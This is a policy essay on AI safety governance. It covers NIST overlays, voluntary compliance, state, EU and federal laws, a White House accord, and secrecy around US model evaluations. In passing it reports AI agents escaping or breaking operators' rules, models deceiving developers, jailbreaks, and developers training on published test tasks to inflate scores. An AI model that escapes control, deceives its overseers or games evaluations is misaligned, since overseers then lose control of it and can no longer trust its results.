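Readers can miss new advice when they use an old framework to find it. In the October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA advise limiting an agent's network access, if possible to a list of approved destinations, and they label this advice with the framework's code for protecting networks. Their advice to give agents clear instructions about the limits of their task has no code. A security team that checks only the coded items would miss one of the few measures that it has probably never needed for ordinary software.

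### The overlays promised for 2026

Control overlays are more specific than profiles. NIST has a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies and many companies use. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adapts them. NIST stresses that the AI overlays are voluntary and that organisations can use as much or as little of them as they like.

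The catalogue's "least privilege" control, for example, means giving people and programs only the access they need. In a January outline, NIST (2026) kept this control and added an explanation for AI that predicts or classifies. The organisation should work out the minimum access for its users, its models and the automated processes that supply those models with data. A security team can add this to a review it already carries out. Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible for the work, described the approach as "not a rip and replace" in Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*.

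The outline assumes that the organisation already has NIST's "moderate" set of nearly 300 controls in place. A bank may well have them, but the guesthouse does not. NIST asked reviewers whether it should assume something else.

Overlays also have a narrow purpose. In one of the outline's two examples, an employer uses software to screen job applications. The overlay would help the employer stop outsiders from tampering with the software or stealing applicants' data. It would not help the employer find out whether the software rejects too many women, so an employer could apply every control and still discriminate.

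NIST planned five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for AI developers. The first drafts are late.

| When NIST gave the date | What it planned to publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| After the August 2025 concept paper | First draft overlay | Late 2025 |
| January 2026 | Overview and draft overlay for predictive AI | April to June 2026 |
| May 2026 | Draft overlay for predictive AI and new draft of the Cyber AI Profile | Summer 2026 |
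| May 2026 | Draft overlay for agents | Late summer or early autumn 2026 |

In early December 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only the concept paper and the January outline. The project had a new name but no draft overlay. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments".

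On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a related draft that classifies attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them, with a focus on agents and with comments due by 18 December. NIST builds its overlays by matching such attacks to controls in the catalogue, so the draft should help with the overlay for agents. In the meantime, companies that already use agents have to do the matching themselves, using the general catalogue and the October guidance.

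### Testing tools and starter kits

Some readers find software more useful than a document. In May 2024 the British institute released Inspect, a free, open-source program for testing AI models. A team can use it to run the same test on several models, or choose from more than 100 ready-made tests. If a guideline recommends a test and the institute publishes the code, companies don't have to guess what the institute meant, and they can compare their results.

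However, Inspect is for people who can program, and they still have to decide which tests matter and what counts as a bad result. Singapore's starter kit for testing applications built on language models is closer to what a deployer needs. The version released for public consultation in May 2025 covered four common problems: false statements, undesirable content, disclosure of confidential data, and users who trick the system into misbehaving. The kit combines advice with tests that companies can run using Singapore's own testing software. The hotel chain could use it to check whether the booking assistant reveals guests' details.

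Both tools are better for testing a system before or between releases than for monitoring it in daily use. Participants in NIST's workshops asked whether anyone had assessed commercial monitoring products. An institute could test these products without writing new recommendations, though companies whose products did poorly would complain, and the institute would have to repeat the tests often.

### Whether companies follow voluntary guidance

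There is more evidence on how well companies keep their own promises than on how they respond to institutes' guidelines. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani used only public information to score 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments the companies had made to the Biden White House. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

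A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The low security scores therefore probably make the protection look weaker than it is. They do show that outsiders couldn't check whether the companies had kept this promise.

Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Simeon Campos and Henry Papadatos, of the French non-profit SaferAI, assessed the safety frameworks that 12 companies had published since the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%. Few of the companies had set numerical limits on acceptable risk.

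The companies had never agreed to those 65 criteria, so a low score does not mean that a company broke a commitment. The researchers also assessed documents, and a company can write a good framework and ignore it, or follow careful procedures it never describes. The 52% figure is still useful to an institute because it suggests that companies could improve considerably by copying one another.

Developers can cite a guideline without changing their practices. Microsoft, for example, has organised its public reporting on responsible AI around the four functions of NIST's AI framework (govern, map, measure and manage). This makes the reports easier to compare with the framework, but it does not show whether NIST changed what Microsoft does, since a company can sort its existing work under new headings. Citations will also become weaker evidence of voluntary interest as laws encourage them. California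 already requires large developers to describe how they take national and international standards into account.

The figures that institutes publish mostly measure interest in their guidance, not whether it changes what readers do. In slides from March 2026, NIST reported about 400 responses to its questions on the security of AI agents, more than 290 organisations in its consortium and over 1,700 registrations for one webinar.

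NIST's experience with cybersecurity suggests that this gap could last for years. NIST published the first version of its Cybersecurity Framework, one of its most popular publications, in 2014. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the responsible agencies had determined how widely the framework was adopted in only three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

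### Measuring a change in practice

To find out whether a guideline changes what companies do, an institute has to know what they did before they read it. It could pick a few recommendations that companies would leave a record of following, such as naming someone to review suspicious cases, and survey the same companies before publication and a year later. The survey should include companies that took no part in the consultation, because those that commented are more likely to have already been doing what the guideline recommends.

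An institute could run an experiment to compare two versions of a guideline for small deployers. Suppose 200 guesthouses agree to take part, and the institute randomly gives half of them the full guideline and half a one-page version. Some months later, testers posing as fraudsters try to get an invented guest's details from each guesthouse's AI assistant, and the institute counts how many owners notice within a week. If 30 of the 100 with the full guideline notice and 45 of the 100 with the short version do, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. The short version probably works better, but the institute could not say by how much. Guesthouses that volunteer are also likely to be more careful than the rest.

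There are too few frontier developers for this. An institute can instead ask each one, in confidence, which of the ten practices in the October guidance it already followed when the guidance came out, and ask to see the records. A year later, the institute could repeat the questions and check some of the answers itself, for instance by staging a harmless incident and timing the response. If a company that had adopted all ten practices took as long to stop a runaway agent as the year before, the institute would need to change the practices.

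## How lawmakers and regulators use voluntary guidance

An AI safety institute usually can't make companies follow its advice, but other parts of government can. Legislators can refer to a guideline in a law, a ministry can copy it into a binding notice, a government department can write it into a contract, and a judge can use it to decide whether a company was careless. The institute often has no say in these decisions and may not have written the guideline for such uses.

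### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives guidance the least legal force. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it approaches incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices. The law doesn't name any document the developer has to follow.

However, once the company publishes its framework, it must comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company copies a recommendation from a NIST guideline into its framework, the recommendation becomes enforceable against that company only.

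Laws that hold companies to their own safety frameworks give them a reason to write those frameworks vaguely. A company that promises "appropriate testing" is much harder to sue than one that promises 500 hours of testing. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI denied the accusation and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

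California's SB 53 gives federal guidance more force on incident reporting. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office can designate a federal guidance document as an alternative if its reporting standards are at least equivalent to California's. A developer that chooses this alternative satisfies the state's reporting duty by meeting those standards and breaks California law if it doesn't meet them. The October 2026 guidance on AI agents from NIST, NSA and CISA could become such an alternative only if its advice on notifying the government is at least as strict as California's rule.

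Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to resemble California's law more closely. The New York law is due to take effect in January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### From the EU's AI Act to its Code

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on AI companies, and the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. These duties have applied since August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

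A duty to provide "adequate" cybersecurity doesn't specify which protections an engineer should install, so independent experts wrote the Code, with contributions from nearly 1,000 participants. The Commission and a board of member states judged it adequate in August 2025, so companies could rely on it to show compliance.

| Stage | A company that signs the safety chapter | A company that does not |
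|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Carries out the Code's measures and reports on them to the AI Office | Has to show that its own measures are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code |
| Ordinary supervision | The AI Office mainly checks whether the company keeps to the Code | Can expect more requests for information and for access to its models |
| Suspected breach | The Commission can demand documents, test the model and order changes | The same |
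| Fine | The Commission takes the company's commitments under the Code into account | The same maximum, without that consideration |

Companies can legally decline to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta declined in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. Signing makes a company's dealings with the EU's AI Office more predictable but does not give the company immunity, because adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act.

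Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled if the company doesn't reduce a serious risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion.

The Code is meant to be temporary. Once European standards bodies agree on a suitable standard and the EU officially adopts it, a company that follows the standard will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. This will give the company better legal protection than the Code does.

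The Code can also give force to American and British guidance, because signatories have to use the best available testing methods and the institutes in Washington and London publish some of them. If the British institute finds a better way to test safeguards, the AI Office may ask why a company in Paris isn't using it. The US institute has to oppose burdensome foreign regulation, but foreign regulators can still use its published papers.

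### South Korea's ministerial notices

South Korean legislators put general duties into the AI Basic Act and left the science ministry to specify how companies should carry them out. If a system is above the compute threshold and the other conditions are met, its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The developer must also have a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry.

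The ministry can issue a notice that makes the Korean institute's technical advice part of a legal duty without another vote in parliament. This lets officials update the details quickly, but companies must follow them, whereas the European Code is voluntary.

So far the law is enforced less strictly than its text suggests. A company that neglects these safety duties first receives an order to correct the problem, and risks a fine only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That amount would matter little to a frontier developer, though the publicity might.

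### Government contracts

A government can also make guidance a condition of doing business with it. NIST's SP 800-171 explains how organisations outside government should protect sensitive federal information. NIST cannot compel anyone to follow it, but the US Defense Department has long put it into contracts. A contractor that falsely claims to follow the guidance can be sued for triple damages under the False Claims Act. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle allegations of this kind.

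A department that buys AI agents could do the same by requiring suppliers to follow the ten practices in the October guidance. It wouldn't need a new law, and suppliers might well follow the practices for their other customers too, because running two versions of a product is expensive. But a company that doesn't sell to the government could ignore the requirement.

Purchasing rules can also spread requirements that are hard to test. A July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). Testers can measure accuracy with factual questions, but they may honestly disagree about whether an answer on immigration is neutral.

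The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar objection to OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules. The blueprint includes evaluations of severe risks, outside audits and a "procurement gate", all of which, according to the paper, rely on methods that do not exist yet. Agencies should have a working test before they make passing it a condition of a contract.

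### What a careful company would have done

Someone harmed by an AI system may sue its developer or deployer for negligence, and an American court would then generally ask whether the company took reasonable care. A government guideline is useful evidence because it shows what precautions the company could have known about. Following the guideline helps the company's defence but doesn't guarantee a win.

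The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* from 1932. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the American coast after their crews missed the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could similarly hold an AI company liable for ignoring a guideline, even if all its competitors had ignored it too.

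NIST never finished its guidelines on misuse, so a company sued over an injury could argue that the second draft does not represent settled practice. The injured person could reply that the draft still warned the company about the danger. A final version would make the injured person's argument much stronger.

Legislators can make compliance with voluntary guidance a legal defence. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of AI 600-1, NIST's profile for generative AI, or with another recognised framework. Referring to the latest version keeps the law up to date, but it also lets NIST change the defence by revising the profile. If NIST deleted half the profile, companies would have to do less for the same protection. If the law referred to the 2024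 version instead, companies might keep following outdated advice because it protected them in court.

These uses all require the guidance to be public. A judge, for example, cannot compare a company's conduct with a text that only the government and a few companies have seen. In August 2026, large AI companies and the White House agreed on a voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier models, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

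### The White House accord

The most prominent American promises on AI safety now come from the companies' leaders. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories. The accord calls for four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

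1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that access outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company corrects any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the auditors.

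The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no penalty for breaking it. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

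The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. No deadline applies to the auditors' work, so a company could hire an auditor in December and meet its commitment even if the audit took two years.

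The auditors also need standards to audit against. Each company can set its own minimum standards, and has until a month after hiring the auditor to do so. Six auditors could then write six favourable reports that nobody can compare. A company with strict standards might get a worse report than one with lax standards.

Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The author is an auditor, and auditors would benefit from such rules, but the argument is sound. If a company picks and pays its own auditor, and there are no rules for what an audit must include, a cheap and undemanding auditor has an advantage.

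CAISSI could help at little cost by turning the ten practices in the October guidance into a checklist, and the six companies could agree to have their auditors use it. The auditors' reports would then at least cover the same questions.

The accord is still an improvement on the voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden White House. Fifteen companies made these commitments in 2023, and Apple joined the following summer, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies did not have to hire an auditor, so outside researchers later had to rely on public information to check whether they kept their promises.

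Breaking the accord could also have legal consequences in some cases. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. If a signatory falsely advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the commission could in principle bring a similar case.

### Bills in Congress

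Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed putting more of this into law. Their first attempt, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), came out in June as a discussion draft. It would write the American institute into the 2020 statute that gives NIST its duties on AI, so a president could no longer abolish the institute by executive order.

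The institute's guidelines would remain voluntary under this draft. Its duties would include advising on how to protect models against jailbreaks and theft, and examining safeguards against the use of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The institute would also analyse reports from compulsory audits of frontier developers to improve its guidelines. These reports would finally give it regular evidence of what companies do with its advice.

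The draft would also override some state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a narrower bill they had developed as part of the same plan (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a much stronger role for existing guidance than it has in California. Large developers would have to incorporate widely accepted practices into their safety frameworks, not just describe how they approach them. The frameworks would also have to meet minimum requirements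 set by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.

The under secretary would have only 180 days to write those requirements, so officials would probably borrow heavily from existing texts, including NIST's unfinished guidelines on misuse. The penalty could reach $1 million per violation per day.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The bill counts safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a weak test for a very useful model. Taken literally, it would allow a model with $300 billion in expected benefits to carry an expected loss of $200 billion, even if the people who might die were not the ones who benefited. If a licensed organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary,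 who could suspend the model.

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. General laws would remain in force, so people could still sue for negligence.

The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). That month, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but expected slow progress. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. According to Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, this could bring a federal standard and tougher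 oversight, but state laws will still differ.

The Trump administration has also opposed some state laws in court. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Pillsbury also notes that Trump's June order on AI security rules out compulsory licensing. For now, developers in the United States still have to follow state laws unless Congress or the courts override them.

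### Voluntary advice or binding rules

One advantage of voluntary guidance is that governments can issue it faster than they can pass and enforce laws. US agencies published their advice on AI agents within months of the first disclosed escapes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. ChatGPT did not exist at the time of the proposal, and legislators had to add the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

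Voluntary cooperation can also make companies more candid. OpenAI's lawyers might have objected to sharing unreleased prototypes with the British institute if it could have fined the company based on the test results. An institute without such powers can also more easily admit that it is unsure about a recommendation, because nobody will be punished for following advice that turns out to be wrong.

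Companies can still be candid about safety problems under binding rules if the body that collects reports is separate from the one that punishes violations. American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. An AI safety institute could similarly collect confidential reports of near-misses from AI companies, which now have little reason to report them.

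The main argument for binding rules is that they reach companies that would not follow guidance voluntarily. Better guidance will mostly help companies that already want to improve. FAR.AI found that some leading models are far easier to jailbreak than others, and an attacker can choose the company with the weakest safeguards. A rule that applies to every company also removes the disadvantage a careful company faces when it pays for testing and delays that its competitors can avoid.

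Governments should make a few basic duties compulsory and leave most methods to guidance. Reporting serious incidents, publishing limits on acceptable risk, and letting outsiders test the most capable models are good candidates because their value doesn't depend on which testing technique is best. Advice on how to filter training data or run a red team changes too quickly to be written into law.

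### One recommendation written two ways

When a guideline could affect fines or lawsuits, companies have more reason to argue over its wording. Model providers, unlike most other participants, had their own workshops with the experts who drafted the EU Code. Providers know the most about what is technically possible, but they also have the most to gain from weak language.

Some changes make a text both easier to enforce and less demanding. The June discussion draft in Congress counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident. The British institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, so every developer would have had incidents constantly. The July bill counts unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Companies can tell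 more easily what they have to report, but they would not have to report a jailbreak that exposed dangerous knowledge and had not yet hurt anyone.

The choice of words matters just as much for a single recommendation. A guideline on testing safeguards might read:

> Before release, developers should have skilled people try to get past the model's safeguards for about as long as a determined attacker would.

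A regulator could write the same recommendation as a rule:

> Before releasing a model, the developer shall have at least three outside testers spend 300 hours trying to get past its safeguards. The developer shall not release the model if the testers obtain forbidden answers to more than 10 of the 200 requests in the annex.

A good safety team would probably do better with the guideline, because it could spend 2,000 hours testing a dangerous model and 20 testing a weak one, and switch to automated attacks when these become more effective than people. But an auditor would struggle to prove that a company had broken the guideline, because "skilled" and "determined" are so vague.

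An auditor could check the rule in a day from the testers' contracts, time sheets and results. But a company could satisfy it with three incompetent testers, or by training its model to refuse the 200 requests in the annex and little else. Safeguards with a true failure rate of 7% would also pass by chance about one time in six, so a company could repeat the test until it passed. The regulator would have to add rules on the testers' qualifications, secret requests and repeated tests, which would soon make the one-sentence rule much longer.

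A third version keeps most of the developer's freedom and still gives the auditor something to check:

> Before testing begins, the developer must publish who will test the safeguards, for how long, and what result would stop the release, and must explain any departure from the institute's current advice.

Britain has long used a similar approach, called "comply or explain", for the boards of listed companies. The institute can raise its recommended number of hours whenever attacks improve, without any change to the legal duty. A company could still choose lenient numbers, but it would have to do so publicly and before it knew the results. A regulator could then concentrate on the companies with the worst explanations.

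## Money, independence and secrecy

A law that makes developers explain any departure from an institute's advice is useful only if the advice is current and trusted. To give such advice, the institute needs staff who can test frontier models, access to those models, and freedom to publish its findings. It also needs some independence from the companies it tests and the politicians who fund it. These needs conflict, because companies give access more readily to an institute that won't embarrass them, and politicians prefer to fund one that helps them.

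### A small budget and no director

The American centre, now called CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. If a tester costs $300,000 a year, including salary, computing and office space, the American budget would pay for 33 testers and the British one for more than 260. The American centre can borrow experts from other agencies, such as the NSA, but it also has to write guidelines, help with standards and assess foreign models.

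The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, summarised the year's departures in a letter to the commerce secretary. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job in April after four days, and many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July, after about three months. Since then, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also run the centre. An acting director with another full-time job can approve routine papers but will have less time to defend a recommendation that a large company dislikes.

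If Burns's old employer was the reason, the case shows a difficulty that any institute faces. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that build them, so an institute that refused to hire them would lose much of the available expertise. Institutes can instead require new staff to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employers.

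### Closeness to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so it is unclear what the arrangement involves. Critics fear that political staff could alter or withhold findings to please the technology industry. Others told the AP that the centre might gain prominence and perhaps more money.

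The second argument is stronger than it may sound, because decisions about AI in Washington now come from people close to the president. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). This task force agreed on deadlines with the companies that signed the White House accord. If the centre wrote a checklist for the companies' auditors, it would need someone on the task force to ask the companies to use it.

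The British institute is also close to its head of government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's adviser on AI, and credits the institute with more influence across government than its American counterpart has. Even so, the institute has continued to publish results that embarrass large companies.

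Closeness to politicians becomes dangerous when they can change or stop a finding without outsiders noticing. An informal reporting line makes this easier because it may leave no record of who asked for what. The centre could adopt a written rule that lets the White House see a report a few days before publication but object only in writing and on security grounds. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a comparable arrangement for its unemployment figures, which the White House sees shortly before the public does but cannot change. Such a rule gives less protection to the people who produce the figures. In August 2025, Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner hours after a weak jobs report.

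### What the centre stopped publishing

In June 2026, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The pause was to last while agencies carried out a new executive order, and the centre was to keep testing models for the government.

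Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross that month asking him to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. In August, Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports and to explain why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

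The centre still publishes some of its work, so the Associated Press's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. In October the centre co-wrote the public guidance on AI agents that break their operators' rules, and NIST also lists its new draft on measuring uplift. The centre also continued to publish some test results, including an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July (NIST (2026)), and a joint report with the British institute on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, six days later. Khanna complained that the latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although Trump's AI Action Plan had told the centre to study them and publish its findings as appropriate.

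The centre has published much less about American models, and this was already true before the pause. Fortune (2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models. Only a few appear on its news page. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

American developers are the main readers of the centre's guidelines. They can learn from its drafts how to measure whether a model helps novices make a weapon, but not how much help the government's testers found in existing models or which safeguards failed. Because those findings are unavailable to them, developers have little to compare their own results with.

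### What Executive Order 14409 says

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the order behind the pause, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury and the security agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The head of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials. NIST's director can only advise, through the commerce secretary, and the order does not mention the centre.

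A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days (an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90) before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the aim is to let organisations such as critical infrastructure operators strengthen their defences before attackers can use the model.

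All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, permit or clearance for new models. It also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall below the threshold.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned instead that the government might use its early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers.

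That June, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had improved their security, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). This gave companies a reason to take the second concern seriously, since a developer that remembers it may well decide that volunteering is safer. Companies whose models have not yet attracted attention feel less of that pressure, so both concerns could be justified at once.

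### The framework that nobody outside can read

The order also called for a written framework explaining how developers and the government would work together. A White House official said it was complete by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with invited companies. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported, and no public version appears to have come out by early December.

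According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the government classified the test and the threshold but not the framework itself. Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended the briefings. Attendees told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the final product.

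If these accounts are right, the framework has two weaknesses. It leaves out open-weight models, for which a review before release matters most. The government can still test an open model once it is public, but by then attackers have it too. The review also comes late, because testers examine nearly finished versions to see what users will get. If they find a serious problem on day 25, the company can add a filter or postpone the launch, but it can hardly retrain the model on data without dangerous material in the remaining five days.

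### The case for secrecy and the case for openness

Secrecy serves a purpose in testing. If an agency publishes its questions, developers can train their models on the answers, even by accident, and a high score no longer means much. If it publishes the exact score that triggers a review, a developer can adjust its model to score just below it. Publishing a detailed hacking test might also teach attackers a technique or reveal which systems the government considers hard to defend.

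On the other hand, companies cannot plan for unpublished rules. A developer that intends to launch a model in March needs to know by January whether to allow 30 days for a review. Large companies can ask the officials they met in August. Smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from those meetings, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), although Forlini's sources said that some smaller companies attended.

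Secrecy also hides mistakes. If the NSA set its threshold so high that no model qualified, the public could not distinguish that from reviews that were working well. And the centre cannot tie its public advice to a secret threshold. For example, a developer cannot use a guideline that recommends stronger protection of the weights for every covered frontier model if it doesn't know whether it has one.

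A coalition of 28 groups made several of these arguments in a September letter to Trump, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but wanted it to disclose the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They also pointed out that Congress was writing its own AI rules and needed to see the administration's.

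Most of the disagreement goes away if one considers each part of the process separately.

| Part | Main danger of publishing it | Main danger of keeping it secret | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and solutions | Developers train on them and attackers learn from them | Outsiders cannot find errors | Secret, with outside reviewers who have security clearances |
| Abilities that the test measures | Very little | Companies prepare for the wrong risks | Publish |
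| Threshold | Developers aim just below it | Companies cannot plan | Describe the level of ability and keep the exact score secret |
| Deadlines, security rules and ways to appeal | Very little | Companies outside the meetings fall behind | Publish |
| Results for a named model | Attackers learn which model to use | Customers and other developers learn nothing | Publish after the company has had time to fix serious flaws |

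NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of what an institute can safely publish. It describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

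Company security teams learn from this result that a model anyone can download may be able to break into a small, badly defended network, and that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. Attackers learn the same, but they get no instructions and could have found out by trying the model themselves. The institutes also explained that the network had no active defenders, so readers can judge how far the result applies to their own networks.

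An agency can publish sample tasks as well, provided it keeps similar ones secret. If a model solves 90 of 100 published tasks but only 55 of 100 secret tasks of equal difficulty, the testers should suspect that it was trained on the published ones and rely on the lower score. However, someone has to keep writing new secret tasks, which is expensive for a centre with a budget of $10 million a year.

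The White House is right to keep the tasks and the exact threshold secret, but protecting them is a poor reason to withhold the whole framework, which the government did not consider sensitive enough to classify. The White House could black out a few passages and publish the rest.

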